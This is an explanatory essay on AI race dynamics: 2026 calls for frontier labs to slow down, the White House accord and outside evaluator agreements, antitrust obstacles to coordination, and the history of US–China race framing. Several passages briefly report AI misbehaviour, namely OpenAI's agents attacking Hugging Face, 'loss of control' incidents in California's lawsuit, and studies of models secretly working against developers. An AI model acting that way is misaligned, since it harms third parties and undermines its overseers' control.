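The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By late September it had more than 1,300. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

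Unlike the 2023 letter, the frontier lab employees' letter didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes it as a request to prepare for future coordination. Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may reflect recent regulation. The government had already held back models at two companies, which no industry body had done. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of US officials' findings.

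### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

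Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow development by themselves.

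Other leaders responded warmly but vaguely. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes three of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be worked out. He linked it to his company's call for an industry-wide standards body. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

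Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would do little about a race in which companies use their newest models internally to build better ones.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model's launch.

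These leaders disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But none of the four who replied to Amodei accepted a specific limit on speed.

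### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The chief executive of Microsoft, a founder of both the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, attended the meeting but left without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

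The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might later become law.

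Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't limit the speed of development either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord's main advance was that Meta and xAI accepted outside assessment in principle, which their leaders hadn't promised when they replied to Amodei.

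### What the companies have done since October

Anthropic has kept much of its promise about evaluators. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

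Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but it still chooses who evaluates it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have also made a deal in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them.

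OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR, for example, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and some unreleased models.

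But they don't have the access of an ordinary employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that there were no standards for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

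OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord. He also worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, which the company's announcement didn't mention.

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it to help develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent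 commitments.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei's proposals. The releases show that a company slowing down alone risks falling behind. They didn't necessarily break a promise, since Hassabis had supported the direction of Amodei's plan without agreeing to a speed limit.

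### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and thinks they would need government support. Antitrust law is a major obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict when competitors agree to restrict output. If OpenAI and Google agreed not to release new models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would fear losing customers to the other. A court could treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies never discussed prices.

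Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim. Antitrust law can also cover agreements about research. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

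Companies still have lawful options. Each can slow down independently, as Anthropic did. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government. They can also do research and set safety standards together, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such arrangements against any harm to competition. A shared standard that required certain tests before release would probably be easier to defend than a fixed delay, although the tests might take just as long.

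A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is legally riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has challenged public invitations to collude. Agreements that leave competition intact therefore carry the least legal risk. An effective agreement to slow down would have to weaken competition, at least over speed, so companies would probably need Congress to exempt the agreement from antitrust law or mandate the slowdown.

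### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies would gain most from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that laboratories with large legal teams would end up writing the rules aimed at them and keeping others out.

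Amodei replies that the law should apply only to frontier companies. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Exempting smaller companies answers Le Pogam's objection for most of them. It does less for a strong newcomer, which would face the full cost of testing and audits just as it began to threaten the leaders.

The effect of a waiting period would depend on which models it covered. If every company had to wait 90 days after training any new model, the leaders would probably keep their lead. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, it would mostly delay the leader and give others time to catch up.

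Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the proposed law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors might have thought the rules would favour Anthropic, or that the delay would cost it little, but we can't tell which from one morning's trading. The danger could be real even if Anthropic would profit from a slowdown, but its financial interest is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits. Amodei himself proposes that a qualified agency decide how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards.

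### Did any of this change incentives?

Amodei believes that competition between companies can reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, caution gives a company an advantage in recruitment that the race models leave out.

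The evaluator pledges partly fit this account. OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's promise, but in a weaker form. Both companies have withheld some access, in part to protect their intellectual property. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the commitment has not entirely survived "contact with reality". He adds that by trying to lead the field and set an example, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

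The industry bodies have mainly spread good practices. Of the five factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation, the bodies have worked mostly on trust, by exchanging information and giving outsiders access. That could make a later slowdown easier, since Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities. But none of the bodies penalises a company for rushing or compensates one that waits. Any such pressure has come mostly from governments, as when California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

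Amodei no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He wants compulsory rules, as in aviation and medicine, but still opposes a pause, mainly on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

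## How did the AI race come to be seen as a race between states?

Amodei's main objection to a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, depends on seeing AI as a contest between countries. That view spread between 2016 and 2021, above all in the United States. People who held it often cited the national AI plan that the Chinese government published in July 2017 and Vladimir Putin's statement that September that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

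China's leaders already had reasons to think of AI in national terms. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the ancient Chinese game of Go. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment". Jeffrey Ding worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had also published the first race model.

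Chinese officials were following American policy too. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to keep the US military ahead through new technology, and the Chinese armed forces responded by investing more in AI. The Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and some analysts see similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. Ding thinks American policy may have partly inspired the plan. He also warns that people easily assume a foreign government interprets events as they would.

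### What China planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, finished *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July and published it on 20 July. By 1 August four specialists had put all of it into English, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council set goals for three dates (the dollar figures are Ding's conversions):

| Year | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and ethics |
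| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | First norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
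| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) | More complete laws and ethical norms |

Ding cites an estimate that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the core industry would have had to grow tenfold in three years to meet its target.

The 2030 goal drew the most attention abroad. In DigiChina's translation, China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center". *China’s Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in the English edition of a Chinese business magazine, has "premier global AI innovation center". But the original adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no equivalent of "the" or "a", so a translator could also write "a major world centre for AI innovation". That wording would allow for major centres in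 other countries.

The same sentence sets a high standard for Chinese AI in any translation. In DigiChina's translation, theories, technologies and applications "should achieve world-leading levels". In the summary in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they will "generally be world-leading", which allows for weakness in some fields.

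The State Council itself used the competitive language that foreign readers noticed. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage", and planned to use AI in military command and equipment. But it never named the United States or described a contest that only one country could win. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and was behind in high-end chips, encouraged open-source sharing, and invited foreign companies to set up research centres in China.

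### Safety, law and AGI in the plan

The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It promised research on who is liable when AI causes harm, a system for tracing responsibility, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. Work on safety rules would start with self-driving vehicles and service robots, which were closest to wide use. Regulators would oversee algorithms from design to use, and a national platform would test AI products.

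Some of these promises concerned the government's own security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The State Council also wanted early warning of threats to national security and secrecy, and it expected AI to detect changes in public mood and play an "irreplaceable" part in maintaining social stability. Its stated long-term concern was AI's effect on social ethics, not a disaster caused by an uncontrollable system. It did promise to work with other countries on common problems, including one translated as "robot alienation".

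The plan doesn't mention AGI. Its closest reference is a research goal of combining people and machines so that learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The 2030 goals include breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" but set no date for matching human ability in all areas. A team in the 2013 model is trying to reach a single finishing line before its rivals, whereas the State Council was mostly planning the growth of an industry, in which a country that came second could still earn a great deal.

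### How people abroad misread it

Ding wrote his report in March 2018 partly to correct four common beliefs about China's AI policy.

China's AI push began before the State Council's 2017 plan. The Chinese government had already issued a plan in May 2016, which CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council acted. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, add that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

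The second belief was that the government directed everything from above. Ding found that ministries were competing for control. Four agencies had shared responsibility for AI under the 2016 plan, but the State Council put the office carrying out its new plan inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its own three-year plan, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. Companies, laboratories and local governments also pursued their own interests.

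The third belief was that China was winning an AI arms race. To check this, Ding estimated each country's share of the world total in four areas and averaged them:

| Area | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial AI | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | 17% | 33% |

Some people argued that China's huge supply of data would outweigh its weaknesses. On these figures, data would have to count for about five times as much as each of the other areas for the two countries to tie.

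Ding calls the index a first attempt, and its measures are crude. For example, he used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data. The index also covers only one moment in a field that was changing fast. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from about 11% a year earlier. His figures are good evidence that China was behind in early 2018, but weak evidence about whether it would catch up.

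The fourth belief was that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety. As evidence against this, Ding pointed to a November 2017 book from Tencent's research institute and a government think tank. It examined the Asilomar AI Principles in detail and called for "strong regulations". But Chinese institutions had little contact with foreign researchers on the subject. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked for a Chinese institution. He was Andrew Ng of Baidu, and he left the company soon afterwards.

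Ding also presented his views to a US congressional commission. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, he thought anxiety about China's plans might be overblown, although China led the world in AI patents and publications.

### Putin's talk to students

Putin made his remark on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised careers event in the Yaroslavl region. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records his opening remarks, which were about history, choosing a profession and keeping up with other countries. He told the students that competition was "always strong", but that he meant competitors, not enemies.

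Putin then told students that AI brought huge opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He said that whoever took the lead in AI "will be the ruler of the world", in the translation in AP's *Putin* (2017). He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. According to GantNews, he promised that if Russia came out ahead, it would share what it had developed with other countries, as it already did with nuclear technology.

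Putin gave up little by promising to share, because Russia was not close to leading. Still, his remark sounds like a declaration that Russia had joined a race when it is quoted without the sentences that followed, which make it at least partly a warning against letting any one country dominate.

### How others used the plan and the remark

The remark quickly became news around the world, and Fortune (2017) had reported it by 4 September. That day Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. He mentioned China and Russia, and expected every country with strong computer science to join in. Musk was warning against such a race but accepted that it was coming.

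Other writers turned the remark into a general rule about power. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with the remark but leaves out what Putin said about monopoly and sharing. It then describes his view as having become commonplace in the world's capitals and cites China's 2030 goal. Although the essay argues against an arms race, it helped to spread the idea's best-known slogan.

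American officials and their advisers made more use of the Chinese plan. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, spoke at an event held by the same think tank. Both urged the US government to answer China's plan with a strategy of its own. Ding cites a report of the event with "Sputnik moment" in its headline, the comparison the Chinese advisers had made after AlphaGo. He also notes that a National Security Council memo for President Trump, which was about 5G networks rather than AI, referred to China winning the "algorithm battles".

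Defense One (2018) reported in April that China was pursuing plans to lead in AI while the United States had no strategy. Yet according to the Chinese book that Ding translated, the United States had issued more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country. Advocates of more spending in each country could point to the other's plans, a pattern that resembles the reaction terms in Richardson's arms race equations.

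### What the two events caused

China's plan led ministries to write their own plans for carrying it out, and 15 government offices took on parts of the work. Its effect on the United States is harder to measure. Schmidt and Work used the plan to argue for a national strategy, and early in 2019 the White House launched the American AI Initiative and the Pentagon published its own AI strategy. The plan probably strengthened the case for both, but the order of events doesn't prove that either depended on it.

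American worries about Chinese AI began before the plan. In February 2017 Elsa Kania, later one of the plan's translators, testified to a congressional commission about China's military use of AI. That spring the press reported on a Pentagon study of Chinese investment in American technology. The study, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, warned that the United States might lose its technological superiority if it gave China access to the same technologies at the same time. Officials who wanted to limit Chinese investment therefore already had an argument, and once the plan was published they could also cite a date and a stated ambition.

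Putin's remark seems to have changed very little by itself. He announced no programme or spending in it, and Russia adopted a national AI strategy only two years later, with the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The remark was useful mainly as a quotation, because it made leadership in AI sound like a single prize that would decide who held power, though Putin gave no reason in it to believe that.

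### Early warnings

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, were among the first to warn about race rhetoric, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), written in November 2017. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as competition between companies for a limited number of researchers and the ambitions of countries like China. But they distinguished the risks of a race narrative from the risks of an actual race.

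The race narrative can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who believe in a race may treat careful discussion as a delay and foreign researchers as opponents. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the concern that when people see AI as a fierce competition instead of a shared project, they first drop the considerations that slow the work down. An actual race also gives developers a direct incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict between states.

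The first risk can also lead to the second. If the situation is a stag hunt, a government that constantly hears that its rival is racing has a reason to race too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma calmer language would make no difference.

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding made a related argument in their November 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Beyond the AI Arms Race*. They warned against zero-sum thinking, in which every Chinese gain counts as an American loss. Ding's earlier report contains some of the evidence for their view. Researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and China was a major market for American AI hardware. From 2016 to 2017, the number of US-backed investments in Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 to 20, and the number of Chinese-backed investments in American ones from 19 to 31.

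Ding thought these links showed that both countries could gain from AI, while the Pentagon study treated Chinese investment as a way for American technology to leak out. Each could be right about part of the trade, since better medical software in China does the United States little harm, but better missile guidance might do a lot.

CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) objected to describing AI as a race between two competitors. It argued that many countries and companies would compete over many different uses of AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship. *Killer Apps* added that falling behind was less dangerous for each country than rushing unsafe systems into use because it believed it was in a race.

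Despite these warnings, talk of a US–China AI arms race became increasingly prominent over the following years, according to *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024).

### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the United States should use and develop the technology. Schmidt, its chair, and Work, its vice-chair, had both called for an answer to China's plan. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, is organised around competition with China. One of its two main parts is about defending the country, and the other is about winning what the commissioners called the technology competition.

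The commissioners thought China had the talent, resources and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They argued that American economic and military power depended on technological superiority, which was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They also saw a contest of values, because the Chinese government was using AI for surveillance and repression and might spread these methods abroad.

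The commissioners' reasons are more substantial than Putin's slogan, and none of them depends on AGI. But they support a long competition over chips, talent, weapons and standards more than a race with a finish line. A country that came second in that competition would lose markets and some military advantage, but it could keep competing. The reasons also don't show how much safety is worth giving up to stay ahead.

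The commissioners recognised the dangers. They recommended that only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that the United States seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that those two countries would comply. In the models' terms, they expected a rival to break an agreement that nobody could verify.

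The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, says the report epitomises "AI nationalism". The investor Ian Hogarth had used that phrase in 2018 in *AI Nationalism*, which argued that progress in machine learning could create instability between states. AI Now objects that the report ties a country's place in the world to its AI development. This is fair criticism of treating AI as a single winner-takes-all prize, but it doesn't address the commissioners' narrower worries about particular weapons or surveillance systems.

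Much of the report is about ordinary industrial policy. The commissioners wanted government funding for non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. Staying ahead meant slowing China as well as moving faster at home, so they also recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Such controls became central to American policy from 2022.

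## How did the US–China race come to dominate AI policy after 2022?

The National Security Commission on AI had recommended that the United States stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the policy of slowing China began before most politicians were paying much attention to AI.

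### The chip controls of October 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make such chips. An AI chip needed a licence if it passed a threshold for computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections, until the Commerce Department restricted those too in October 2023.

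The Commerce Department justified the controls on military and human rights grounds, saying China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. These reasons would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. The department didn't discuss whether the controls might make developers in either country less careful.

That question has no single answer in the race models, because a wider lead can make the leader more careful but may also tempt a desperate laggard to gamble. The danger of such a gamble was probably small in 2022, when no Chinese developer had a powerful enough system, but it would grow as Chinese models improved.

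China's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to protect its "sci-tech hegemony". The controls also encouraged Chinese officials to increase support for their own developers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*. More than a dozen local governments offered researchers subsidised computing power, in some cases using restricted American chips bought through resellers. In spring 2024, ten government agencies called one leading AI company in a single month to urge it to build Chinese models.

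### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most explicit official call for an AGI race came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose twelve members advise Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, the commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for national defence orders.

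The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half matches how most researchers use the term, but the second half is closer to superintelligence. A government could build AI that meets the first description without gaining the advantage it expected from the second.

The recommendation included no evidence that China had an AGI programme. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. His argument gives a reason to care who leads, but it doesn't show that a crash programme would be safe, and the recommendation didn't address accidents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted and defended a government AGI project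 five months earlier.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also works only if the government knows what to build, and researchers still disagree about what AGI is. In November 2025 President Trump also compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that programme applies AI to scientific research and doesn't aim to build AGI.

### DeepSeek and the speech in Paris

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. The Wall Street Journal reported that it nearly matched OpenAI's best model at a fraction of the cost. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, while Amodei argued for tighter chip controls.

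R1 was weaker evidence of a Chinese state drive than the reaction suggested. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for it largely through his hedge fund. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1, not the earlier experiments. That run used a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls, so R1 was clearer evidence of a gap in the first version of the rules than evidence that controls couldn't work. Liang had said in 2024 that his problem was getting chips, not money.

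The Chinese government became much more involved after R1's success. Premier Li Qiang told officials that China "finally has a model it can be proud of", according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. A month after R1's release, Xi Jinping met Liang and other technology executives and urged them to concentrate on AI.

American policy after R1 is a poor test of the 2013 model, in which a close rival makes the leader less careful. The policy seems to fit the model, but it had already begun to change. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so he can't have been reacting to it. The order had required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. R1 then became a popular reason for the change.

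On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He said that safety concerns wouldn't disappear altogether, but he didn't discuss whether haste could cause a disaster that left nothing to win. The United States didn't sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

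Vance came closer to the reasoning of the race models that May, when a *New York Times* interviewer asked him about pausing. He wondered whether China would pause too, and feared that Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. This prisoner's dilemma reasoning is a good argument against pausing alone, but not against seeking a pause that both countries could verify.

The race also changed the debate about domestic regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to senators that a government agency license the most capable models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. Still, the race argument didn't always prevail. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters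 had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

### "Winning the Race"

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration reasoned that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The strategy proposes more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

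The administration compared this contest to the space race, but the reasons it gave, like the National Security Commission's, describe a long competition with no endpoint.

The administration did include safety measures in its strategy. It conceded that researchers poorly understand how the most advanced models work, and it proposed research into understanding and controlling them. It also wanted government tests for national security risks and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. But it planned to do all this while accelerating AI development. The strategy doesn't discuss how faster development might leave less time for that research, or say what would happen if a test showed that a model was too dangerous to build.

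### China's own plans

Chinese leaders took up AGI, or something close to it, before the American commissioners did. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong* AI and preventing its risks. *Tongyong* can mean "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose", which would also describe a chatbot. The statement is therefore weak evidence of an AGI programme, but it shows that China's leaders weren't ignoring the subject.

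In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must recognise where it was behind and become self-reliant in AI chips and software. He described both the opportunities and the risks of AI as unprecedented. In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which says the use of AI devices and agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its power grid, partly to support AI, and plans to connect hundreds of data centres into a shared pool by 2028.

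These plans show that China is a serious competitor, but they mostly measure how widely people use AI rather than how close China is to AGI. Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on China's economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "believe there is no single race, but multiple races". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China chose this approach freely. He told the newspaper that China's laboratories had fallen behind because they lacked computing power, and that some of their leaders had said they might never catch up.

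China's public diplomacy emphasised cooperation. Three days after the American strategy appeared, Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai and proposed an international organisation to coordinate it. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This message served China's interests by implicitly criticising the chip controls and appealing to countries that might buy Chinese AI. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

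Xi and Li discussed danger more readily than Vance did, and Li said countries still needed to agree on how to balance development with security. But neither leader said how much speed China would give up, and Chinese regulators had already made approval easier. At one point each company had to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave acceptable answers. After technology executives lobbied against the rules, regulators simplified the process and let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data. Much of this regulation was censorship, so relaxing it wasn't the same as cutting precautions against a disaster, but it does suggest that fear of falling behind can weaken controls in China as well as in the United States.

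### The first talks: Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The two governments also held official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

After the Geneva talks, China's government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, while the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

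Sullivan later explained that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". A country that is behind has good reason to be suspicious, because a limit on both sides could make its disadvantage permanent. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard gets knowledge in return for restraint, but in Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while withholding the chips needed to build it.

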